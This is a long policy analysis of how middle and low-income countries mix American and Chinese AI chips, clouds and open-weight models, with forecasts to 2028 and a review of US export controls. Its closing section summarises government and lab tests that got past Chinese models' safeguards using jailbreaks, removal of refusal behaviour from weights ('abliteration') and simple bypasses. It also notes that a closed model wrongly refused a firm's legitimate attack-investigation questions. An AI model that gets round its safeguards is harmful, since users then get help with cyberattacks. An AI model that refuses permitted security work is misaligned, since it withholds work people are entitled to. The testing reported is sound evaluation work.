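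Developers choose open-weight models over closed ones because of price. *The Great Divide*, a 2026 Boston Consulting Group study by Lang, Duranton and colleagues, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 cost $1.71 per million tokens in May 2026, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $11.25. But price cannot explain a choice between Qwen, Gemma and Llama, because all three are free to download. Developers can easily switch between them, so they choose based on quality, language support and habit.

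### What carries over from 5G

A mobile operator needs frequencies, sites for its base stations and a large supply contract. A government can object at any of these points, as Japan's ministry did through its allocation of frequencies. Data centres give governments similar chances to object, including building permits, grid connections and, for American chips, export licences. The 5G finding that resistance to Huawei is associated with American troops and arms sales should therefore apply best to chips and data centres.

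Developers can adopt an open-weight model without a telecom tower, a public tender or a treaty. A government cannot apply its security ties to a choice it never hears about, and a developer who regrets the choice can easily switch models. Security ties should therefore be a poor guide to which models developers use, even in countries whose ministries avoid Chinese products.

American evidence supports this split between developers and institutions. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, tracked Chinese and American models through software repositories, scientific papers and patents. Researchers in the two countries engaged with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. Company researchers slightly favoured models from their own country but used both. American patents, however, almost never mentioned Qwen or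 DeepSeek, though they often mentioned Llama, ChatGPT and Claude.

Jin and colleagues attribute the gap to legal review, compliance rules and companies' reluctance to disclose that they use Chinese technology. Timing may also explain part of it, because American patent applications normally become public 18 months after filing. Most of those available by June 2026 were therefore filed before the end of 2024, when few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek. The study also covered only the United States and China. Still, if American researchers use Chinese models this readily, researchers in Jakarta or Warsaw have little reason to avoid them.

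### Lock-in at the model layer

The objection is that models may be easy to replace now but will get harder to replace as users build around them. Chatham House warns that lock-in can happen "through stealth", as a buyer accumulates proprietary interfaces, data formats and staff trained on one system. A benefits office that has written thousands of instructions for one model, and tested its answers with lawyers, would have to repeat much of that work to switch to another.

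The community around an open-weight model can also lock users in. Jin and colleagues compared official releases with versions that outside developers had trained further. In every size class, the best of these versions repeatedly matched or beat the original, and the advantage was largest for small models. A developer who leaves Qwen therefore gives up a large stock of improved versions and the advice that comes with them. Developers in poor countries, who mostly use small models, would lose the most.

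Lang and colleagues expect the lock-in to extend to hardware. Most AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and much of it would need rewriting for Huawei's equivalent, CANN. In April 2026 DeepSeek released its V4 model tuned to run on Huawei's chips, although the company had trained it at least partly on Nvidia's. If other Chinese developers do the same, a country that has standardised on Chinese models may find Chinese chips the cheapest way to run them.

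Rhodium Group considers lock-in difficult at this layer, because changing model providers is far easier than replacing hardware and many companies already use several models at once. The record so far supports that view. Singapore's SEA-LION changed its base model three times in about two years, and Sunbird changed once. But both teams specialize in building models. A ministry that hired a contractor to adapt Qwen would find switching harder, and Qwen's continued lead over Gemma suggests that habit already has some influence.

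American companies also lock in customers through their applications. Thirty-seven American sellers of online business software each earn more than $1 billion a year, and no Chinese seller does, according to Rhodium Group. The American sellers choose the default AI model in products that offices use every day, though some have chosen Chinese models.

### Two blocs, lasting mixtures or a third group

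In 2024 Boston Consulting Group found that countries could still mix products from the American and Chinese stacks. But Lang and colleagues at the firm now think neutrality may soon become harder, as the two stacks grow less compatible and each superpower presses others to choose. They expect Chinese technology to spread along existing ties, since China is the main trading partner of 78 countries in the Global South. The 5G evidence gives this some support, because countries that imported more from China were more open to Huawei.

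Washington and Beijing could also create blocs by contract. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes an arrangement where great powers give middle powers access to AI in exchange for resources or manufacturing capacity, on condition that the access is exclusive. In January, the consultancy DGA Group's *2026 AI Decrypted Report* (2026) forecast that the two powers would lead competing blocs in AI governance. Pax Silica and WAICO largely confirmed this. Yet more than half of the countries in the Huawei study had joined neither by late 2026, and Kazakhstan had joined both.

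Lang and colleagues themselves describe India as a large exception. It is the second-largest market for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it works with the United States on infrastructure, the European Union on governance and the Emirates on computing. They add that most companies outside the superpowers can still mix stacks at manageable cost, but think the room for doing so is shrinking.

Other analysts expect mixtures to last. New Lines Institute's *Tech Stack Diplomacy* argues that the Emirates combine two approaches, with G42 following American terms while state-funded institutes publish cheap open-weight models, some built on Chinese ones. The Austrian institute oiip's *The Great AI Game* concludes that countries outside the two superpowers can choose only between forms of "managed dependency". For now, it says, open models preserve that choice because they catch up with the best closed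 models within months. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks that cheaper, "good enough" Chinese technology may become the default in much of the Global South, which would shift the mixture towards China without creating a bloc.

The most demanding expectation is that middle powers will form a third group. Besides the Brookings plan for pooling resources, Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment could reconfigure*, identifies trends that could make competition in AI more multipolar, including a boom in military technology and the pursuit of sovereign AI. Some consolidation has begun, with Cohere of Canada and Aleph Alpha of Germany, which sell AI to businesses, announcing a $20 billion combination. But in early 2026 Mistral's revenue and valuation were each about 2 percent of OpenAI's. The Bennett School at the University of Cambridge (2026) calls total self-reliance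 in AI an illusion. Rhodium Group sketches two scenarios for 2035, which it does not offer as predictions. In the worse one, separate national projects prove too small to be efficient, and governments quietly accept Chinese capital and components to keep them going.

The cases best support the forecast that countries will keep combining American and Chinese AI. The most common mixture, a Chinese model on American chips, uses each superpower's strongest export. A full split into American and Chinese camps would require Washington to control which models run on exported chips, and none of the published export conditions has done that. A third group of countries is more likely to supply parts of the mixture, such as Mistral's models or Japan's robots, than to replace it.

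### Technological swing states

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, gives middle powers more influence than most of these forecasts do. Tran's "technological swing states" have advanced technical skills and ties to both superpowers, but cannot impose rules on others. (The American think tank IFP uses the term more loosely, for any country with strong reasons to hedge.)

Nobody can fully inspect how a large model reaches its answers, so regulators rely on audits, certificates and documented procedures. The United States and China also cannot easily verify each other's claims about AI. A country whose institutions both sides trust could certify systems, translate between sets of rules and seek political concessions in return.

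Tran finds a different strategy in each of three countries:

- South Korea delays. It sold more than half of its semiconductor exports to China in 2024 but relies on the United States for defence. After Washington tightened its chip controls, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories with American equipment, which bought time before costly decisions.
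- Singapore aligns with different partners on different tasks, and offers its audit and certification rules as common ground.
- India tries to change what governments argue about. As host of the G20 summit in 2023 it moved the discussion of AI from security towards development.

Delay is useful when a government cannot tell which technology or set of rules will win, because it can avoid paying to adopt the wrong one. But Tran chose three countries that already looked like brokers, and does not claim to have shown that their strategies caused their influence. None of the three cases includes a certificate that both Washington and Beijing accepted for the same AI system. South Korea's waivers also depended on American discretion, and in 2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke them.

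South Korea, Singapore and India have since signed both the Pax Silica Declaration and the San Francisco Declaration, which suggests a lean towards Washington. But membership of Pax Silica did not protect South Korean users from the June 2026 order. These countries can bargain over terms, though so far their leverage has not guaranteed them access.

### Forecasts to the end of 2028

The probabilities below are the reference's own judgements as of early December 2026, not published forecasts. They cover three groups of eight countries:

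- Security clients of the United States: Australia, Britain, Germany, Japan, Poland, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.
- Non-aligned middle powers: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Vietnam.
- Low-income countries: the Democratic Republic of Congo, Ethiopia, Madagascar, Malawi, Mozambique, Rwanda, Togo and Uganda.

Each row gives the probability that a country will use Chinese technology at one layer. The probability in each cell applies to each of the eight countries separately, so a forecast of 25 percent implies that about two of the eight will use it.

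| Test, to be met by 31 December 2028 | Security clients | Non-aligned middle powers | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips: at least 1,000 Chinese-designed AI chips are working in the country's data centres | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| Cloud: a national ministry or agency signs or renews a cloud or data-centre contract with a Chinese company in 2027 or 2028 | 25% | 60% | 65% |
| Government use of models: a national ministry or agency runs a service or internal system on a Chinese model, or on one adapted from it | 30% | 75% | 40% |
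| Developers' use of open weights: Chinese base models lead among the country's adapted models | 55% | 60% | 50% |

For chips, cloud and government models, the operator, the government or an established news organisation must confirm the use. Announced plans do not count because they can be dropped quickly, as Malaysia's national Huawei system was after one day. For developers, the test covers the 20 most-downloaded adapted language models that organisations in the country have published on Hugging Face. The answer is yes if more of them are built on Chinese models than on models from any other country. If a country has fewer than 20, all of them count, and a country with fewer than five is excluded.

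The chip forecasts are low because Chinese companies have few chips to sell and American pressure has worked. Rhodium Group also calculates that Huawei's system needs about 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same computing power, which is a disadvantage where grids are short of capacity. Rhodium Group still thinks small installations in important markets could give China a foothold. An installation of 1,000 chips would be enough to meet the test. The forecast for low-income countries is 5 percent because few of them will buy many AI chips from anyone.

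Government use of Chinese models should be common among non-aligned middle powers, several of which have the engineers to adapt them and no strong reason to refuse. Among security clients, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are the most likely to use them. Low-income governments may be just as willing, but fewer of them will build their own systems, and outsiders will hear about fewer of the systems they do build.

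The forecasts in the developer row are almost the same for every group of countries. Chinese developers accounted for 41 percent of model downloads from Hugging Face in 2025 and American developers for 31 percent, according to Rhodium Group, and there is no evidence that military alliances have much effect on this split. The forecast for low-income countries is slightly lower because Gemma's small models suit phones and speech. If the results for developers vary as much between countries as the cloud row does, the claim that security ties don't affect the choice of open-weight models will be wrong.

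#### One estimate step by step

The 25 percent forecast for cloud contracts among security clients starts from their 5G choices. Three of the eight clients (Saudi Arabia, South Korea and the Emirates) used Huawei or were open to it in 2021. The calculation uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, because multiplying odds never gives a probability above 100 percent.

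| Step | Change to the odds | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of eight clients accepted Huawei in 2021 | Starting point | 0.60 | 38% |
| Chinese companies face stronger rivals in cloud than they did in 5G | Halved | 0.30 | 23% |
| Governments have less Chinese cloud in place than operators had Huawei equipment | Cut by a third | 0.20 | 17% |
| One contract anywhere in the national government is enough | Multiplied by 1.5 | 0.30 | 23% |

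Rounding gives 25 percent. The starting point is a count, but the three adjustments are judgements. If together they are off by a factor of two, the forecast becomes 38 percent if they were too harsh or 13 percent if they were too lenient. A single figure also hides large differences within the group, since the Gulf states are much more likely than Japan or Australia to sign such a contract.

Five or more yeses among the eight would count strongly against the estimate. If each country had a 25 percent chance of a yes and their decisions were independent, that would happen only about 3 percent of the time.

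The same method gives about 60 percent for non-aligned middle powers. Four of the eight accepted Huawei in 2021, and Vietnam's later contracts bring the total to five. Stronger rivals again halve the odds. The installed base requires no deduction because Chinese companies are better established in these countries. The last step doubles the odds because a government that hedges may buy from both sides, and one Chinese contract is enough to meet the test. The estimate for low-income countries is slightly higher because Chinese lenders finance more of their infrastructure.

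#### What would overturn the forecasts

The forecasts already allow for some chance of each of the following events. If one happens, the figures should move.

A strong American open-weight model would change the developer row most. Qwen overtook Meta's Llama within about two years, so another change of leader by the end of 2028 is quite possible. DGA Group expected American laboratories to release more open models while Chinese ones kept the lead in adoption. Nvidia and other companies have argued for widely adopted American open models, and the Department of Energy has started a programme for open models in science. There is perhaps a one-in-three chance that an American family gains more new derivatives than Qwen in 2028. The developer forecast for security clients would then fall to about 30 percent. Otherwise it would be just under 70 percent, and the 55 percent in the table is the weighted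 average of the two.

Chinese limits on weights could have a similar effect, but only if they covered small models. Beijing's draft rules do not, and the chance that it will refuse licences widely or lower its thresholds that far by the end of 2028 is about 15 percent. Even then, developers would keep the weights they already have, so the figure in that row would probably fall to about 40 percent. Commercial pressure is more likely to tighten access. Open releases earn little money directly, and Rhodium Group notes that some Chinese developers already require customers with revenue above a set level to negotiate separate licences.

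A new American cut-off would mainly affect government use of models. There is perhaps a 30 percent chance of an order that keeps allied users from a leading American model for more than a month. Such an order would raise the forecast for security clients from 30 percent to about 40, but no further, because these governments could also turn to Mistral, Korean models or American open-weight models. An order that also covered cloud services would have a larger effect, because ministries would have to move whole systems.

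None of these events would change the chip row much, because it depends on Chinese production. Rhodium Group estimates that China could make enough processors for 1.2 million to more than 6 million Ascend chips in 2027. But each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory. South Korean and American companies dominate that market, and Washington bars them from selling such memory to China. The Chinese company CXMT planned to begin mass-producing it in 2026. If CXMT succeeds at scale, Huawei could fill export orders after supplying customers at home, and the 30 percent forecast for non-aligned middle powers should rise above 50 percent.

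## What third countries' choices do to export controls

Most third countries will probably still be buying American chips in 2028, and how well American export controls on China work depends partly on what those buyers do with the chips. The Commerce Department can by itself refuse a licence for a sale to Shanghai, but once chips are in Malaysia, Singapore or the Emirates, it needs companies and governments there to keep them out of Chinese hands.

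A chip in a third country can end up serving a Chinese company in three ways:

- Re-export: a local company buys the chip legally and ships it to China.
- Resale: the owner sells the chip to another company, which may be acting for a Chinese buyer.
- Remote access: the chip stays where it is, and a Chinese company rents its computing power over a network.

American law claims authority over re-export and resale anywhere in the world. Enforcing that authority takes shipping records, inspections and prosecutions in the host country, which may lose business by cooperating. The members of CoCom, the Cold War export-control group, had the same difficulty with Sweden and Switzerland. Malaysia's 2025 permit rule was meant to catch re-exports, but it did not cover remote access to chips, which American law still allowed.

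### From three tiers to separate deals

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced American chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea | Almost unrestricted |
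| 2 | Most of the world, including the Emirates, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Poland and Singapore | Licences up to a national allocation, equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027 |
| 3 | Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia | In effect none |

A trusted company in a second-tier country could get its own chip allocation. According to BIS's official Q&A, the chips of a company with "validated end user" status did not count against its host country's total, unlike those of an ordinary company.

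The quotas would have limited how much computing power could reach China through any one country, even if Washington never identified the customers. But they would also have restricted countries with no record of diversion, such as Poland. Industry and America's partners protested. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025).

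The Trump administration instead bargained with countries separately, including the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia. A deal can secure commitments that a quota cannot, such as G42's monitoring system, but it covers only the country that signs it.

Washington also loosened the controls on China itself. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to sell certain chips to Chinese customers. Shipments of each product to China and Macau could not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. Recipients also had to block unauthorised remote access to the chips, even though Chinese companies could still legally rent better chips in Johor.

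### The remote-access rule

Renting access to chips was legal because BIS opinions did not count remote use as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, explains that American controls therefore did not stop a data centre from serving customers in a country where the chips themselves could not be sent.

Washington moved in stages during 2026 against Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. On 31 May, BIS issued guidance reminding exporters that they needed licences to send chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China, but it allowed existing data centres to keep operating. In August, BIS began examining how Chinese developers rented Nvidia chips abroad, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 model drew attention to the practice, according to Stanciuc (2026), *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*.

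The new rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, which is unusual for a rule that BIS has to enforce. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main provisions:

- A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.
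- "Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
- Data centres that were already providing this much must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".
- Advanced chips for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand need a licence whatever their purpose, unless the buyer or its parent company is based in the United States.

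The rule controls chip rentals indirectly, through the supply of chips. A data-centre owner that wants more Nvidia servers next year has a strong reason to drop Chinese customers or apply for a licence. An owner that already has enough chips has less to lose, although Morrison Foerster reports that the rule contains contestable statements about whether earlier rentals to Chinese customers were legal, which could expose operators to penalties.

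Enforcement depends on knowing who the customers are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that none of the four big American cloud companies would say what share of their computing power served Chinese firms. A host government can demand that information under its own law, and Malaysia is considering doing so. Without it, BIS has to rely on what suppliers know and on investigations after the fact.

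Singapore is on the list of five countries even though it belongs to Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting technology that month.

### How much the controls deny

A simple sum shows why host countries matter so much. Suppose China wants 100 units of computing power. It rents 20 abroad, gets 10 through diversion and makes 30 at home. The controls deny it the rest:

denied = wanted − (rented + diverted + made at home) = 100 − (20 + 10 + 30) = 40

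If host countries then cut the rentals from 20 to 5, the controls deny 55 units, even though neither American policy on direct sales to China nor Chinese production has changed. The gain shrinks if Chinese companies find a substitute. If they replace 5 of the 15 lost units with diverted chips, the controls deny only 50.

ChinaTalk has published real estimates for each source in the example and for one the example leaves out, legal purchases from abroad. The estimates cover chips acquired up to about the end of 2025. They are given in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match the combined peak speed of the chips being counted.

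| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Diverted chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 14 percent of the world's AI computing power, and that rented and diverted chips make up about half of that. Some of the rented machines are in the United States, but ChinaTalk attributes the largest share of them to projects in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* counts only chips that Chinese customers bought openly, and puts China's share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. Rented and diverted chips account for most of the difference.

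Nobody has published a credible figure for how much computing power China wants, so the amount that export controls deny it is unknown. If the new rule removed three quarters of China's rentals, as in the example, China would lose about 770,000 H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of its total. With ChinaTalk's range for rentals, the loss would be between 450,000 and 1.35 million.

#### Estimates of diversion

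Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. The first added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected shipments, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second estimated how many sellers operated in China and how much each one sold, which gave a median of about 700,000.

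The main uncertainty is how much diversion goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators find about a quarter of it, but allowed for anything from a tenth to four fifths. New cases can also change the estimates sharply. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro.

Later evidence suggests that the true figure is in the upper half of Epoch AI's range. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarizes the work of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be about a million H100s. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the figure in H100-equivalents would be higher. The 1.5 gigawatts also covers most of a year more than Epoch AI's estimate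 does.

Trade statistics are a separate way to check for chip diversion. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, but rarely by a factor of six. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of diverted chips.

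#### Estimates of renting

Estimates of rented computing power are even less certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents and an upper bound of 9 million. The upper bound is roughly the computing power left over after American laboratories' own use, so Chinese companies probably rented far less.

The rentals were also growing quickly. The Russian trade site ServerNews, relaying an October 2026 South China Morning Post report, gives a forecast of growth from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If the forecast was right, the November rule matters more for the growth it prevents than for the machines Chinese companies already rent.

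### Signs that the controls work

Moonshot usually puts out a major release about every six months. It expects that gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the company cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). ChinaTalk had doubted that Chinese developers could use distant data centres for large training runs. Moonshot's expectation suggests that rented chips matter a great deal to its work, whether for training or for earlier experiments.

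This is a worst-case forecast from unnamed sources. The rule permits rentals below the threshold and allows licences for larger ones, so Moonshot may not lose all access. A Chinese company that wants the rule softened also has some reason to stress the damage.

The case of Z.AI, another Chinese developer, is further along but harder to interpret. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source blamed part of the delay on American companies' defences against distillation of their models, and said the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a 750-billion-parameter model, GLM-5.4, and said a new design let it match models three or four times larger. A shortage of chips had not stopped the company from improving its models, though the comparison with larger models is its own.

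Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors. Ahmed cites both export controls and the crackdown on distillation, so chips would account for only part of that lag.

Prices are also consistent with the rule keeping Chinese customers away, which should make chips expensive inside China and cheaper outside it. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips cost $2.8 million on the Chinese black market. Outside China, the price of renting a single B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, The Business Times reports. But the black-market price predates the rule, and the rental price fell only 7 percent.

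Host countries are bearing part of the rule's cost. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Data centres in Asia are looking for American customers to fill the empty space. If they succeed, host governments will have less reason to resent the rule.

### Do the controls backfire?

Critics argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Before the restrictions, Nvidia chips provided about 90 percent of China's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese-made chips now provide about two thirds of the computing power that China has bought legally or made itself. *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*, by the technology consultancy Creative Strategies, argues that Beijing will accept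 chips that use more power and do less work to become independent of foreign suppliers. Every good Chinese model then gives Chinese cloud companies another reason to adapt their work to run on Chinese chips.

Beijing would probably have favoured its own chipmakers anyway. When Washington lifted a ban on Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, China restricted imports of it. The critics can reply that Beijing did so because the ban had shown that American supply was unreliable. Both explanations fit the timing, so the shift to Chinese chips is not clear evidence for either side.

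Production figures are more useful, because controls backfire only if they create more Chinese computing power than they remove. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Feith, who argues for controls in a Hudson Institute publication, cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States.

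Huawei's 2026 output is roughly 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, if a B300 equals about 2.5 H100s, the ratio ChinaTalk uses for the closely related B200. At that rate, Huawei would need two to five years to replace the 770,000 lost in the rental example, and its customers already want those chips for other work. At current production, the controls therefore deny far more computing power than they create.

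The answer could change if Huawei solves its memory problem. Rhodium Group estimates that China could make processors for at least 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2027. That many chips would be enough to replace the lost rentals within a year. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment and memory therefore matter as much to this argument as restrictions on chips. The equipment and memory restrictions depend on other third countries, above all the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

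#### Huawei's exports

There is no reliable public figure for Huawei's AI chip exports. Huawei publishes none, and the estimates from Epoch AI and IFP cover its production, most of which stays in China. Known attempts to sell Ascend chips in the Gulf and Southeast Asia had little success.

Huawei's production limits how many chips it can export. If it exported a tenth of its 2026 output, that would equal 6,200 to 16,000 B300s. Washington's first large approval for G42 alone covered up to 35,000 chips of the same generation. A government that refuses American terms therefore cannot simply buy a comparable number of chips from Huawei.

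The controls could still push buyers towards Huawei later. Indonesia, Malaysia, Brazil and Thailand now need Washington's approval to import chips they could import freely a few weeks ago, and some of their data centres have lost customers. A government with that experience may buy a small Huawei cluster as insurance, even if it performs worse. Brazil is a particular risk for Washington because IFP had identified it as a market where American companies needed help against Chinese competition.

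Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) expects Washington to settle somewhere between making technology deals with China and strictly enforcing its controls on chips and computing power. This middle course may be the most awkward one for third countries. If Washington allows more direct chip sales to China while restricting chip rentals in Malaysia, Malaysia loses business to protect a control that Washington is relaxing.

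### Why controls on models work differently

The US government can block chip exports or, as it did in June 2026, cut off access to a closed model, but nobody can recall weights that a developer has already published.

According to BIS, the American rule of January 2025 controlled only the weights of certain advanced closed models, because restricting files that anyone could already download would have achieved nothing. It would have required a licence to store such weights in many foreign data centres, where someone might steal them. BIS never enforced this control, and the November 2026 rule removed the category from the control list. By contrast, China's proposed Announcement No. 48 would require licences to transfer powerful models' weights, but not to use the models online.

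Withholding access to closed models can slow a competitor as well as a customer. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, works only while a developer can collect those answers, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences against it appear to have delayed Z.AI. These defences work without the cooperation of Malaysia or the Emirates, but they can't protect a model whose weights are public.

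Open weights give Chinese developers a way round part of the chip controls. An Indonesian cloud company, for example, could download a Qwen model and run it on Nvidia chips for Indonesian banks. Going by Morrison Foerster's description of the November rule, this seems to need no licence for remote access, since the computing power goes to Indonesian customers and not to Alibaba. The rule might apply if Alibaba ran the service itself or if the cloud company were working on Alibaba's behalf. Other companies can thus run Chinese models for users whom Chinese companies lack the computing power to serve, which gives a developer short of chips another reason to publish its weights. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to respond to the rule by training at home and running their models overseas.

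A third country that adopts Qwen or Kimi helps Chinese developers keep users, reputation and influence over technical standards while the controls are in force, though it does not give China more chips to train the next model. The controls also affect adopters. If they slow Moonshot's releases from twice a year to once, a developer in Jakarta who builds on Kimi will wait longer for each improvement, and an American or French open-weight model will have more time to catch up.

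## What third countries' choices do to safety norms

A country that adopts a foreign AI system also takes on some of its maker's safety rules. These rules can reach other countries in four ways. A company that sells a closed model can enforce them on its own servers, and an open-weight developer can train them into a model that users then download and change. Governments can write them into laws and public contracts, and international organisations can write them into standards. Who can later drop a rule depends on the route, and with an open-weight model it is the user. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) warned that the spread of Chinese open-weight models could affect AI safety and governance well beyond China.

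### Filters on closed services

The provider of a closed model can tighten its filters for every customer at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. The customers' governments usually have no say in the change.

Filters also block legitimate work. Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, used a Chinese model, Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2, to investigate the OpenAI break-in of July. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that a closed American model had misclassified the company's questions about the attack as a request for help with hacking.

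A closed provider's filters limit access to a dangerous skill only until an open-weight model has it. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on the institute's cyber tests as American models from the previous November and February, a lag of four to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag for the later GLM-5.3 at six to seven months.

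### Safeguards inside the weights

The US government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has evaluated a series of Chinese open-weight models. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. A ministry that downloaded GLM-5.2 would get much the same system, without any filters Z.ai runs on its online service.

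CAISI combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half of a set of tasks, a model 400 points stronger should solve about 91 percent of them. GLM-5.2's overall score was close to that of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model six months older. GLM-5.2 matched the best American models on competition mathematics but was far behind on ExploitBench, scoring 21.4 percent to the 57.2 percent of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks.

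The safeguard results depended on how the testers phrased their requests. CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious cyber requests, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The model refused most of the requests both times. But when the testers gave it ten exploit-building tasks with no stated malicious purpose, it never refused. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

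CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because a user who has the weights does not need a clever prompt to get past its refusals. One method, abliteration, deletes the pattern inside the model that is linked to refusals.

#### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. The testers used ExploitBench and a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. Shen (2026) gives the American average on ExploitBench in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

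| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in the most serious kind of attack, running the attacker's own code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

The testers had switched off the outer filters that public users of the American models face, to measure the most those models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. The simulated network was also an easy target, with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

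Z.AI was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on 14 August, it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI said it had added systems to screen risky requests, software to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The wire reporters Baptista and Chen quote the view that Chinese risk management for open-weight models is becoming more sophisticated, but also quote critics who say such safeguards are hard to enforce after release. Only the training is certain to come with the weights, because people who download a model don't have to run the screening software.

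Z.AI's precautions did not hold up well in outside tests. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and so had an interest in this result. But government testers without that interest had already found that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 would attempt exploit work.

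#### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removed data

Moonshot tried a different method with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October. It removed cyberattack material from the training data so that the model would know less about attacks, not just refuse to help with them. In principle this is harder to undo than a refusal, because a user would have to supply the missing material and train the model on it.

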